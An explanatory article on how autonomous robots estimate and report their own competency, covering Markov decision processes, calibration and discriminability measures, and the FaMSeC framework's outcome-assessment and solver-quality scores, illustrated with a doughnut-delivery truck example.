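# Machine self-confidence and competency self-assessment in autonomous robots

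## What a robot's self-assessment is, and what is in dispute

Competency self-assessment is a robot's estimate of how well it can do a given task in given conditions. Roboticists also call it proficiency self-assessment, and one line of work, focused on estimates that the robot reports to people, calls it machine self-confidence. These reports are for people, such as dispatchers, drone operators or rescue teams, who have to decide whether to rely on a robot but cannot inspect its software.

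Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, discuss at length an example in which an autonomous truck has to carry doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it and steal the cargo. The truck's software can only infer the gang's position from sensors along the roads. A human dispatcher, who has little idea how the software picks a route, can approve the run or cancel it before the truck leaves. She might be told that the truck is 80 per cent confident it will arrive. If that figure is too high, she may approve runs that lose the cargo, and if it is too low, she may cancel runs that would have succeeded.

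Israelsen and colleagues doubt that she could judge the truck by watching it, as she would a new driver. People are good at inferring what another person can do from a little observed behaviour, but machines succeed and fail differently from people, so the same inference misleads.

### What the estimate has to specify

Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams*, use the term proficiency self-assessment for a robot's capacity to work out, by prediction or measurement, how good it is at a particular task in particular surroundings. They define proficiency in terms of the probability and extent of success, a time limit, a range of environmental variation and a competency standard, which the evaluator sets for the context. "The truck will arrive within forty minutes, on wet or dry roads, at least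 as often as the dispatcher requires" is therefore a claim about proficiency, while "The truck will arrive" is too incomplete to be one. The standard varies with the task, so a truck that completes four deliveries in five may be good enough for doughnuts but far too unreliable for blood plasma.

A robot's self-assessment can output more than a probability. Norton and colleagues also include measurements that correlate with proficiency or set bounds on it, and explanations of what causes the robot to be proficient or not, which they consider the most sophisticated form.

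Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich (2021), in *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, add that a claim of proficiency should state what it covers. A robot may be proficient at one goal, with one set of hardware, in one environment, but that does not show it is proficient at the same goal with a failing sensor or on another street. A figure of 80 per cent for tonight's run is a different claim from one of 80 per cent for deliveries in this city, even if the same software produces both.

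Researchers disagree about what counts as part of the robot. Norton and colleagues include its sensors, actuators and computing resources in the system whose proficiency is being assessed. Israelsen and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for the algorithms, models and data, and put the hardware in the "context", along with the weather and the traffic. A worn brake is therefore part of the robot under the first scheme and part of its surroundings under the second. This hardly matters for engineering, because both schemes take the brake into account, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to know whether an estimate is about the robot itself.

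### Before, during and after the task

The dispatcher wants the estimate before departure, when she can still cancel. She may want another halfway, if she hears that a road has closed, and a third after the run, to decide whether the truck needs new software or hardware. Researchers call these a priori, in situ and post hoc assessments.

An estimate made before departure depends on what the software's model contained at that moment, so it becomes outdated as conditions change. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes a search-and-rescue robot whose route fills with falling debris after the supervisor has read its confidence report. Recomputing the forecast at every step would keep it current but would waste computing time whenever nothing had changed. Monitoring the robot's current condition often takes less computing time, but it does not predict the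 outcome. For example, a monitor can detect that the wheels are slipping without showing whether the slip will make the robot miss its goal.

After the task, the problem changes from predicting the outcome to explaining it. Norton and colleagues point out that a robot which expected to do well and did badly should consider whether it lacked proficiency or met circumstances outside its control. If the gang happened to be parked at the customer's door, one failed run is weak evidence about the truck's proficiency.

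### Three families of method

*A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) sorts the methods by the kind of algorithm they use.

Test-based methods use ideas from statistical testing to compare a model's predictions with a standard or with the robot's observations, and convert the difference into a score. Israelsen and colleagues cite a method by Guyer and Dietterich that gives a calibrated probability that the robot's total reward will fall within a user-chosen range. Israelsen and colleagues also classify assumption-alignment tracking, which checks whether the robot's design assumptions still hold, as test-based.

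Learning-based methods fit a model of competence to experience. *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence (2020)* describes a simple case, in which a robot moving through a building first judges whether it has met similar surroundings before. If so, it estimates its competence by generalising from earlier episodes; otherwise, it asks a person whether it is competent there. In the paper's data, the robot was competent in corridors but not in laboratory rooms.

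Knowledge-based methods rely on facts that experts have recorded in a database or an ontology (a structured description of things and their relations). A robot using these methods can look up that a task needs a working gripper and that its own is broken.

These categories overlap. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework by Israelsen and colleagues, scores five separate factors. They describe it as mainly test-based, but it also uses learned models and expert-set standards.

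### The Markov decision process

Much of this work describes the robot's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. Its parts are easy to see in the doughnut run.

A state is the model's complete description of the situation, here the positions of the truck and the gang. The actions are the moves the truck can make at each step: straight on, left, right, back, or stay. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the truck got there. The rewards are numbers that encode what the user wants. Israelsen and colleagues use −100 for each step on the road, −1000 if the gang catches the truck, and +1000 for a safe arrival, values they picked arbitrarily for illustration.

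A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. A solver is an algorithm that takes the whole specification and returns a policy, ideally the one with the highest expected total reward from each state $s$:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) makes later rewards count for less.

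Suppose there are two routes, and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that discounting hardly matters. The short route takes two steps on the road, after which the truck arrives with probability 0.8 and runs into the gang with probability 0.2. Its expected reward is −200 + 800 − 200 = 400. The long route takes six steps and succeeds with probability 0.95, so its expected reward is −600 + 950 − 50 = 300. The solver picks the short route, and the chance of arrival is 80 per cent. If the designer raises the penalty for capture from 1000 to 3000, the expected reward falls to 0 for the short route and 200 for the long one. The solver switches to the long route, and the chance of arrival rises to 95 per cent, although the roads, the gang and the truck's engine haven't changed. The figure on the dispatcher's screen therefore depends partly on the rewards and penalties the designer chose, and a truck with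 a higher penalty for capture can report more confidence than one with identical hardware and a lower penalty.

The figure also depends on the solver. Value iteration, the textbook method, sweeps through every state and action until the values settle. It provably finds the best policy, but it takes too long on a large road network. Designers then use approximate solvers such as Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the current state. Its results improve the longer it runs, so a truck with a slow processor may get a poor policy even on an easy map.

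If the sensors do not cover the whole network, the process becomes partially observable, and the software has to work with a probability distribution over the gang's possible positions. Roboticists call this distribution a belief, a technical term that does not imply the software has a mind.

Even a perfect solver can fail the dispatcher, because the process is only somebody's model of the task and may be wrong. Gautam and colleagues suggest that a robot could find the fault by recording each state, action and next state, then comparing the observed frequencies with the model's transition probabilities. A large discrepancy means that the model misdescribes the world or the vehicle. If the frequencies match but the task keeps failing, it is more likely that the rewards do not express what the user wanted.

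### Calibration and discriminability

A single run cannot show whether the 80 per cent figure was any good, since both outcomes are compatible with it. Over many runs, there are two separate things to check.

Estimates are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If the truck reports an 80 per cent chance of arriving on each of 100 runs, it should arrive on about 80 of them. It is overconfident if it arrives on 60 and underconfident if it arrives on 95. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with arrival counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the truck forecasts 0.8 on ten runs and arrives on eight, its score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If it arrives on only five, its score is 0.34.

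An unreliable truck can still get a good Brier score. One that arrives once in ten runs and always forecasts a 0.1 chance of arriving scores 0.09, better than the reliable truck's 0.16. Its accurate forecast is useful if the dispatcher can send something else.

Discriminability is how well the score separates runs that succeed from runs that fail. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. If three successful runs have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and two failures have scores of 0.65 and 0.3, the success has the higher score in five of the six success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Scores assigned at random give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

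A robot's forecasts can have either property without the other. For example, two trucks might each make ten runs and succeed in eight. Truck A forecasts 0.8 every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, and its forecasts don't help the dispatcher choose which runs to cancel. Truck B forecasts 0.55 for each of the eight successes and 0.45 for each of the two failures. These are poor probability estimates, and its Brier score of about 0.20 is worse than Truck A's 0.16. But its AUC is 1, and a dispatcher who learned to cancel every run forecast below 0.5 would cancel both failures and keep all eight successes. A study that reports only one of these measures therefore omits information the dispatcher needs.

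Norton and colleagues list a measure closely related to discriminability, the accuracy versus rejection curve. It plots how well a robot does on the tasks it accepts against the share of tasks it declines. Truck B goes from 80 to 100 per cent success by declining two runs in ten. Truck A can expect no gain from declining runs, however many, because it has no basis for choosing which ones to decline.

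Norton and colleagues' wider set of measures includes the error in predicted completion time, the warning time between predicting a failure and its occurrence, and a scheme that rewards correct decisions, penalizes wrong ones and assigns a separate value to declining. In their running example, a robot that fetches bolts and screws for a gearbox computes low confidence and says, "I am unlikely to pick up the bin without dropping it." The person asks why, and the robot has to recognize that its first message was not enough. The set includes measures for each stage of this exchange: the assessment, the message, the person's understanding, and the robot's reading of the person. Norton and colleagues describe the set as a starting point, and some of the measures still lack robust experimental validation.

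### What the 80 per cent is about

None of these measures shows what the estimate represents. "I am 80 per cent confident I will arrive" is phrased as a statement by the robot about itself, but a programmer can put almost any number into that sentence, whatever that number measures.

The figure may be about the road, meaning that the truck and the gang do not meet in 80 per cent of the ways the evening could go. This is a world-directed estimate, an estimate of how events will turn out in which the truck is one more moving object. A computer in the dispatcher's office with the same map and the same probabilities would produce the same figure.

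A self-assessment may be an ability-directed estimate, which is about what the vehicle can do. For example, the truck can evade the gang on four runs out of five with this load, top speed and planning software. Israelsen and colleagues give a more detailed example, in which the truck can avoid the gang over a range of 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts at no more than 50 km/h, as long as the roadside sensors stay between 0 and 30 °C.

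The estimate may instead be about the vehicle's present beliefs. The software currently places the gang north of the river and assigns an 80 per cent probability to that placement being correct. If it is correct, the road is clear. This is a state-directed estimate, because its subject is one of the system's own current perceptions, beliefs or predictions.

Testing what changes a robot's confidence figure shows what the estimate depends on, but not what it is about. The figure might fall from 80 to 60 if a bridge closes, the brakes wear down or half the sensors are switched off. Similarly, a weather forecast gets vaguer when the barometer breaks, but it is still a forecast about rain.

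The field's definitions do not settle this either. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, describe machine self-confidence as a robot's trust in its own functional abilities, which sounds like a judgment about ability. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, define it more broadly to include uncertainty about the environment, the agent's own state, and whether its models of uncertainty suit the task at all. The sample sentences that Norton and colleagues wrote for the bolt-fetching robot are also mixed. In one, the problem is a table in the way of the arm, and in another it is a gripper that cannot open wide enough. None of the sentences is about whether the robot's current perception of the bolt, the bin or the table is correct.

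The difference matters for theories of consciousness. On a higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious because the system represents that state in a suitable way, so what a representation is about matters more than its accuracy. Even a well-calibrated forecast about roads and motorcycles has the wrong subject for such a theory, whereas an estimate about one of the truck's own present perceptions would have the right kind, though the theory might also require more.

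## Confidence computed by simulating the task

Machine self-confidence began as a set of values that people entered by hand. Hutchins, Cummings and colleagues coined the term in *Representing Autonomous Systems' Self-Confidence through Competency Boundaries* (2015). As Israelsen and colleagues describe the method, designers used their expertise to set indicator values for each system, and a graphical display alerted the supervisor to gaps in the system's perception or decision-making while it worked. Israelsen and Ahmed object that an expert would have to assign a value in advance for every situation the robot could meet. For example, if nobody had rated the doughnut truck for flooded streets, the dispatcher would have no value to consult when the streets flooded.

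*Computational Mechanisms to Support Reporting of Self Confidence of Automated/Autonomous Systems* (Kuter and Miller, 2015) proposed deriving confidence from the plan itself. The method suits planners that use symbolic facts to break a task into smaller tasks. A procedure called counter-planning searches for events that would make the plan fail, and a repair procedure then looks for ways around them. A delivery plan that depends on one bridge, with no detour, receives less confidence than a plan with several detours. According to *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018), the method's weakness is that it relies on a fixed knowledge base, so it works only in environments that its builders already understand well.

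*Towards Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Sweet, Ahmed and colleagues, 2016) considers both the probability of success and how sensitive that probability is to uncertainty in the data behind it. Suppose two trucks each have an estimated 80 per cent chance of arriving. If the motorcycles are slightly faster than the planners assumed, the first truck's chance drops to 78 per cent and the second's to 40 per cent. On this approach, the second truck should be less confident, even though both trucks had the same original estimate.

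### Agent, context, outcome and standard

FaMSeC keeps Hutchins and colleagues' idea that a score should reflect what an expert designer would look for, but the planning software computes the score from quantities it already produces while solving the task. Israelsen and colleagues think experts mostly compare the behaviour they predict or observe with the behaviour they require. Each FaMSeC score therefore measures the margin by which the agent exceeds or misses a competency standard.

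The evaluator who sets the standard could be the dispatcher, the bakery owner, an engineer or a city official. Israelsen and colleagues also allow a monitoring program or the agent itself to apply it. The outcomes are the results the evaluator cares about, such as delivery time, the number of damaged doughnuts or the truck's courtesy to other road users. The standard sets acceptable levels for these outcomes, such as a limit on delivery time or the number of police tickets. The bakery owner and the city official can correctly reach opposite verdicts on the same run.

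FaMSeC assesses the competency of the agent, meaning the software alone, in a particular context. A new cargo may not affect that competency, since software that can deliver doughnuts can probably deliver bread. A late instruction to save fuel or avoid potholes might affect it greatly if the designers never planned for it.

Assumption-alignment tracking lists the designers' assumptions and checks each one. Israelsen and colleagues see FaMSeC as a complement to it and have two concerns about relying on such checks alone. First, a complicated agent rests on so many assumptions that the checking programs could need more computing than the agent does. Second, a broken assumption often changes the odds of success without determining the outcome. For example, the truck might plan badly and still arrive because a motorcycle broke down. FaMSeC instead simulates the task under all the assumptions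 at once and examines the results.

### The five factors

FaMSeC's five factors originated in Matthew Aitken's work at the University of Colorado Boulder. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey by Israelsen and Ahmed, describes this work as a measure of a machine's perception of its own ability. The table gives the question behind each factor and a change to the doughnut run that should lower its score.

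| Factor | Question | Change that should lower the score | Worked-out FaMSeC calculation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Does the formal task match what the user wants? | The dispatcher's instructions leave the rewards uncertain | No |
| Model and data validity | Does the model fit the world well enough? | The model divides time and space more coarsely | Only candidate measures |
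| Solver quality | Does the solver find a good enough policy? | The solver samples fewer possible futures | Yes |
| Outcome assessment | Will the policy's results meet the standard? | The truck must first visit a distant location, or the deadline gets tighter | Yes |
| Historical performance | What does past experience suggest? | The truck did badly on the same roads before | No |

Outcome assessment is the only one of the five factors that concerns what the agent achieves rather than how it does so. The 2017 survey listed only outcome assessment and solver quality as having a quantitative form, and they are still the only two factors that Israelsen and colleagues work out in detail.

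Each of the two calculations also assumes that the other factors are sound. Outcome assessment, for example, assumes that the model is right, that the rewards express the user's wishes and that the solver has found the best policy. These assumptions make the mathematics manageable, but the score is most likely to mislead when one of them is false.

### Outcome assessment

Before the truck leaves, its software has a model of the task and a policy, so it can simulate the delivery by drawing the gang's movements and the truck's slips at random from the model's probabilities. Israelsen and colleagues usually record each run's total undiscounted reward, which they call $z$. One run might end at the bakery's customer with a total of 600, and the next might end in capture with −1300. A thousand or more runs give an estimate of the range of results the policy can produce.

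The evaluator supplies a number $z^*$, the lowest acceptable total. For each of $n$ simulated runs, the software measures how far the result lies above or below $z^*$, and averages the gains and the shortfalls separately:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(z_i - z^*,\,0) \qquad L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(z^* - z_i,\,0)$$

Both averages run over all $n$ simulations, so a run that misses the standard adds zero to $G$, and a run that beats it adds zero to $L$. Financial analysts use the ratio $G/L$ to judge investments and call it the ratio of the upper to the lower partial moment. It equals 1 when gains and shortfalls balance, and it has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to show to a dispatcher. Israelsen and colleagues therefore map it to a scale from −1 to 1. In the simplest version of their formula, the outcome assessment is

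$$I_O = \frac{G - L}{G + L}$$

Suppose a policy produces a total of −5 or 25, each with probability one half. If the evaluator requires at least $z^* = 0$, the average gain is 12.5 and the average shortfall is 2.5, so the score is 10/15, or 2/3. At $z^* = 10$, the gain and shortfall are both 7.5, so the score is 0. At $z^* = 20$, the gain is 2.5 and the shortfall is 12.5, so the score is −2/3. The robot, the world and the 50 per cent chance of meeting the standard are the same in all three cases, but raising the standard changes the report from fairly confident to fairly unconfident.

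The difference $G - L$ equals the average result minus the standard, so the sign of the score depends only on whether the policy beats the standard on average. The sum $G + L$ is the average distance from the standard in either direction. A policy that beats the standard by 10 on average scores close to 1 if its results hardly vary and close to 0 if they vary enormously.

### Why not just report the expected reward?

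The solver already computes an expected reward for every state, but Israelsen and colleagues reject comparing it with a minimum, for several reasons. An evaluator would have to set a minimum for every state, including many that the truck will never reach. Expected reward is also an average, which hides rare disasters. The reward scale is partly arbitrary, because a designer can double every reward, or make similar adjustments, without changing the agent's behavior. And since the number exists mainly to help the solver choose actions, a dispatcher has little reason to care about it.

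A meta-utility is a separate measure of how well the whole decision process serves the evaluator. The first candidate was cumulative prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people judge risky choices. According to the theory, people compare results with a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains and give too much weight to extreme events. This is a reasonable model of how a dispatcher judges results, but its curves are hard to fit to an individual. The ratio of gains to shortfalls still uses a reference point and separates gains from losses, but it doesn't need any curves.

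Israelsen and colleagues also say that a meta-utility should ideally give a higher score to a policy with a higher expected reward. Their ratio does not always do this. In the delivery example described earlier, the short route gives a total of 800 with probability 0.8 and −1200 with probability 0.2, while the long route gives 400 with probability 0.95 and −1600 with probability 0.05. The solver chooses the short route, which has the higher expected reward but the lower confidence score. With $z^* = 0$, the short route has an average gain of 640 and an average shortfall of 240, for a score of 0.45, while the long route has 380 and 80, for a score of 0.65.

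A low score can reflect a mismatch between the solver's goal and the evaluator's measure, even when nothing is wrong with the truck's abilities. A dispatcher who hates losing cargo might fairly say that the score is right and the solver is wrong.

### What the delivery simulations showed

With a penalty of 100 per step and a reward of 1000 for arrival, the truck meets a standard of $z^* = 0$ if it arrives within ten steps without capture. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a typical delivery 10,000 times using the optimal policy. The results formed two clusters, one for arrivals and one for captures, with captures slightly more common. The score was below zero. Since the policy was already optimal, the low score suggested that the difficulty came from the map and the starting positions.

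They then compared three maps of decreasing difficulty, with 1000 simulations on each. On the first map, the truck could not reach its destination without being captured, and the confidence score was −1. The second offered a few ways to escape, but success depended on the gang making helpful moves, and confidence stayed low. The third had several escape routes and several paths to the destination, and confidence was much higher than on the other two.

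These results show that the score responds sensibly to the map, but some very different situations produce the same score. For example, the formula gives 1 whenever every simulated run beats the standard, even if each beats it by a single point. Israelsen and colleagues nevertheless describe a score of 1 as certainty that the agent will vastly exceed the standard. The score is also 1 when failures are possible but too rare to appear in the simulations. If 1000 simulations contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, which may be too high for medical cargo.

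Scores in the middle of the range can hide even more about how often a policy succeeds. Suppose a policy beats the standard by 10 in 99 per cent of runs and misses it by 330 in the other 1 per cent. The average gain is 9.9, the average shortfall is 3.3 and the score is 0.5. Another policy beats the standard by 297 in 10 per cent of runs and misses it by 11 in the other 90 per cent. Its averages are 29.7 and 9.9, which also give a score of 0.5. A dispatcher who reads 0.5 as "will probably succeed" would be right about a robot using the first policy but badly wrong about one using the second.

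Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and offer ways around it. If only success and failure matter, the software can ignore the size of the margins and divide the probability of beating the standard by the probability of missing it. Converted to the same −1 to 1 scale, this ratio becomes $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of success, so the first policy scores 0.98 and the second −0.8. The software can also compute the score at many values of $z^*$ and show the dispatcher how fast confidence falls as the standard rises.

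Total reward is a crude measure. A truck that spends a long time dodging the gang loses reward at every step, so its score mostly reflects how quickly it can arrive and barely reflects how well it evades capture. Generalized outcome assessment, an extension of the method, replaces reward with a ranked list of outcomes. For example, capture might have rank 0, late arrival rank 1 and arrival on time rank 2. The software counts how many ranks each outcome is above or below the standard, and adds one rank to every acceptable outcome so that just meeting the standard counts as a gain.

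If the probabilities of capture, late arrival and punctual arrival are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the evaluator will accept a late arrival, the gain is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3 and the shortfall is 0.2, so the score is 0.73. If the evaluator will accept only a punctual arrival, the gain is 0.5, the shortfall is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7, and the score drops to −0.17. A dispatcher can discuss these standards without knowing anything about rewards, so asking her about them seems to me an improvement over asking her for $z^*$.

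### Solver quality

A poor result can come from a hard task or a poor plan. Outcome assessment cannot distinguish between these causes, so FaMSeC scores the solver separately. In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues compared solver quality to an athlete's ability, and outcome assessment to the prospects in the game. A very able player may know that her team is too far behind to win, while a weak player may expect to win because he is too naive to judge the game.

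Judging a solver requires something to compare it with. The optimal policy would be best, but if the truck had it, the truck would use it. Israelsen and colleagues therefore compare the solver on the truck, the "candidate", with a "trusted solver". This is a slower program that can use more time, memory or processing power than is available on the truck, though it need not be perfect.

Israelsen and colleagues compare two policies by the distributions of total reward they produce in simulation, since any policy can be simulated. Comparing the values the policies assign to each state fails when one solver covers the whole map and the other covers only the part within reach. Comparing how much of the map they cover also fails, because a policy can cover everything and still be bad.

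They measure the difference with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For two normal distributions with means $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ and standard deviations $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_T$ (C for candidate, T for trusted), its square is

$$H^2 = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_C\sigma_T}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_T^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_C-\mu_T)^2}{4(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_T^2)}\right)$$

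The doughnut truck's rewards form two clusters, so treating them as normally distributed is questionable. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this and give another version of the distance for histograms.

The distance alone is not enough, since it is the same whether the candidate is better or worse. It can also exaggerate trivial differences. If one solver always earns almost exactly 1 and the other almost exactly 2, their distributions do not overlap and the distance is close to 1. But if rewards across many tasks run from −1000 to 1000, nobody should care about one point. The formula therefore adds a sign and a scaling factor, where $r_H$ and $r_L$ are the highest and lowest rewards in the training data:

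$$M_S = \operatorname{sgn}(\mu_C-\mu_T)\,\sqrt{\frac{|\mu_C-\mu_T|}{r_H-r_L}}\;H \qquad\qquad I_S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-5M_S}}$$

A solver quality $I_S$ of 1 means the candidate solver matches the trusted solver. A score near 0 means it is much worse, and a score near 2 means it is much better.

These equations differ in two places from the ones that Israelsen and colleagues print. Their 2018 paper correctly subtracts the trusted solver's mean from the candidate's, but their other paper reverses the order, which would give a better candidate a score below 1, contrary to their own description. Both papers also divide $M_S$ by 5 in the exponent, where the equation above multiplies it by 5. Since $M_S$ lies between −1 and 1 as long as both means fall within the reward range, dividing by 5 would confine every score to between about 0.90 and 1.10. Multiplying by 5 fits the papers' results better, since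 they report scores as low as 0.002 and as high as 1.995 and describe the score as levelling off near $M_S = \pm 1$.

For example, suppose the trusted solver averages a reward of 500 and the candidate 300, both with a standard deviation of 100, and the reward range is 4000 wide. The Hellinger distance is about 0.63, the scaling factor is about 0.22 and the solver quality is about 0.66. If both standard deviations are 400 instead, the two distributions overlap much more and the solver quality rises to 0.90. The candidate still averages 200 less, but that difference is smaller relative to the variation between runs.

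A high score only means that the candidate does well compared with the reference. In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues wrote that the trusted reference solver will probably do very badly on some tasks. On such a task, a mediocre candidate could match it and score 1. A score well above 1 is therefore also a warning that the reference needs replacing.

### Predicting the trusted solver's results

The trusted solver needs more computing power than the truck has, so the truck cannot run it before every delivery. Israelsen and colleagues borrowed a solution from research on empirical hardness models, which predict how long an algorithm will take on a new problem based on its performance on earlier ones. They run the trusted solver on many tasks in advance and train a surrogate model to predict its rewards on new tasks. Before each delivery, the truck simulates only its own solver and compares the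 results with the surrogate's prediction.

For the doughnut problem, Israelsen and colleagues generated 500 random road networks of 8 to 35 intersections and kept 341. They dropped the rest because the roads were too dense for a person to follow easily, or because the truck started right beside its destination or the gang. They trained two small neural networks, one to predict the trusted solver's average reward and the other its standard error. The inputs were the number of intersections and the probability that the truck moves in the direction it chooses.

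This description of a delivery omits the distances between the truck, the gang and the destination, which Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge are probably relevant. Two maps with 20 intersections each get the same prediction even if the gang starts nearby on one and across the city on the other. The surrogate's errors remained large after training. Israelsen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the randomness of the outcomes, and argue that the error matters less because the two solvers' rewards often differ by a lot. That argument is weaker when the rewards are close, which is when a dispatcher would need a precise comparison.

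The main text describes the trusted solver that the surrogate imitates as looking eight moves ahead, but the appendix on training describes it as looking three moves ahead. One of the candidates in the surrogate experiments also looks three moves ahead, so if the appendix is right, part of the experiment compares that candidate with a prediction of its own performance.

### How far ahead the truck should look

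The experiments on search depth avoid this problem because they simulate both solvers directly. Israelsen and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search and varied only its depth, the number of moves it looks ahead. On a map of 13 intersections, they took depth 9 as the trusted solver. Depths 6 to 10 performed about equally well, and depths 1 to 3 did much worse.

On a map of 45 intersections, with depth 25 as the reference, only depths 22 and 28 came close to matching it. Depths 7 and 10, which would have been good enough on the small map, scored very badly. A truck that moved from a village to a city with the same software would therefore lose much of its competence, and a supervisor who had watched it only in the village would have no warning. This is the best argument for scoring solver quality separately, since a record of successful deliveries would make the problem harder to see.

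Looking further ahead did not always help. On the large map, a solver that looked one move ahead scored 0.83, better than solvers that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the middling solvers looked far enough ahead to detect danger but not far enough to find a way past it, so they waited and collected penalties. The one-move solver kept driving because it detected almost none of the danger.

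The benefit of planning further ahead also depended on how reliably the truck moved. In the surrogate experiments, a three-move solver scored slightly above the reference when the truck went in its chosen direction 25 per cent of the time, and slightly below it at 75 per cent. A one-move solver was moderately worse than the reference at 25 per cent and much worse at 75 per cent. This makes sense, because a long plan is worth little if the truck rarely follows it, but the uncertainty about the surrogate's reference applies here too.

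### A bad policy on a good map

One of the two scores, the outcome assessment, depends on the other. Israelsen and colleagues took the easiest of their three maps, which had several escape routes, and ran the truck with a policy from a solver that had not converged. Every simulated reward was below zero, so the average gain was zero and the outcome assessment was −1, the same score the truck got on the map where it could not arrive.

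The score of −1 was a correct forecast, because a truck with that policy was going to fail. But a dispatcher who saw only this score would probably blame the roads and cancel the delivery instead of letting the solver run longer. A low solver quality alongside the −1 would suggest that the policy was the problem, while a solver quality near 1, based on a reference she had reason to trust, would suggest that the task itself was too hard. Israelsen and colleagues conclude that the software should report at least these two scores together.

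The dependence runs only one way. A poor policy can make a manageable delivery look hopeless, but a hopeless delivery does not make the solver-quality score less trustworthy. This affects how to combine the factors into a single figure. A simple average could hide one fatal weakness behind four good scores. Israelsen and colleagues have not settled on a method, but they suggest reporting the factors side by side or taking the lowest, perhaps with some adjustment for which factors depend on which.

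### Checking the scores against results

The strongest direct check of both scores together uses the 341 road networks. For each network, Israelsen and colleagues computed the outcome assessment and the solver quality, then simulated a single delivery. Deliveries succeeded more often where both scores were high. Some also succeeded by luck where both were low, as expected if the scores express chances. Israelsen and colleagues had fixed the formulas beforehand, so they did not tune them to fit this comparison. They did not report an AUC or any other measure of how well the scores separated successes from failures. Because the deliveries were simulated, the result shows that the scores summarise the simulator's behaviour well, which is easier than predicting a real truck's.

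Researchers have checked the forecasts themselves by applying the Brier score to outcome assessments in robots with learned world models. The score's main attraction is that a forecaster cannot improve its expected score by hedging or exaggerating. If the true chance of arrival is 80 per cent, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Forecasts of 0.5 and 1.0 have higher, and therefore worse, expected scores of 0.25 and 0.20.

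The Brier score needs a probability, though, and the standard outcome assessment does not produce one. The policy that succeeded in 99 per cent of runs and the one that failed in 90 per cent both scored 0.5, so no rule could convert 0.5 into the right probability for both. The version that ignores margins can be tested with the Brier score, because $p$ follows directly from $2p - 1$. The standard version is therefore harder to validate, although a dispatcher might find it more informative because it includes the size of the gains and losses.

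Accurate forecasts are only part of what a user might want. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked teams in its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme to specify measures for four properties:

- Coverage: does the assessment include everything that affects competency?
- Correctness: does it capture the effect of each influence?
- Fidelity: does it predict the level of competency accurately?
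- Reliability: does the agent keep performing at the level it stated?

The Brier score measures fidelity. A truck whose assessment ignored rain could still score well through a dry summer, and the lack of coverage would appear only when the autumn rain came. To test coverage, designers have to think of the right conditions and then deliberately vary them.

Israelsen and colleagues compare the danger of false confidence to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability, partly because they lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. They point to two features of FaMSeC that may help. First, the factors can check one another, since low solver quality casts doubt on a high outcome assessment, and a poor model casts doubt on both. Second, the standard comes from outside the agent, so the agent cannot lower it.

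Both protections are limited, as they acknowledge, because most of the data still come from the agent's own model of the task. Suppose the model assumes that the gang never crosses the river, but the gang does cross it. The truck simulates hundreds of safe deliveries and gets a high outcome assessment. The solver quality looks fine too, because the trusted solver plans with the same false assumption. An external standard does not help either, since the truck compares it only with simulated deliveries. If the standard consists only of rewards, the agent may also earn a high score for unwanted behaviour by exploiting a loophole in the reward function.

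### The three unfinished factors

The model and data validity factor could catch the mistake about the river. Like Gautam and colleagues, Israelsen and colleagues would check the model against a record of the truck's runs, in their case by calculating how probable that record would be if the model were correct. Statisticians have tests of this kind for fully observable Markov chains, and related measures exist for some models with hidden states. But a truck about to make its first delivery in a new city has no record to test, and the dispatcher wants her answer before it leaves. She could look for signs of trouble once the truck is moving, and FaMSeC's developers have used a measure of surprise to trigger reassessment during a task. Before departure, formal methods might at least show whether the model allows the truck to reach its destination with some minimum probability.

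Alignment with user intent is harder to measure because it depends partly on the dispatcher's preferences, which the software can't observe directly. Israelsen and colleagues split it into correctness and coverage. Correctness is whether the rewards rank outcomes as the user would, and existing techniques for inferring people's preferences from their choices could help test this. Coverage is whether the model contains everything the user cares about. If the dispatcher cares about noise at night and the model has no variable for noise, no choice of rewards will fix the omission. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that measures coverage. A good one would also have to give the same score to two models that describe the same task in different ways, which is difficult when a task has infinitely many equivalent descriptions.

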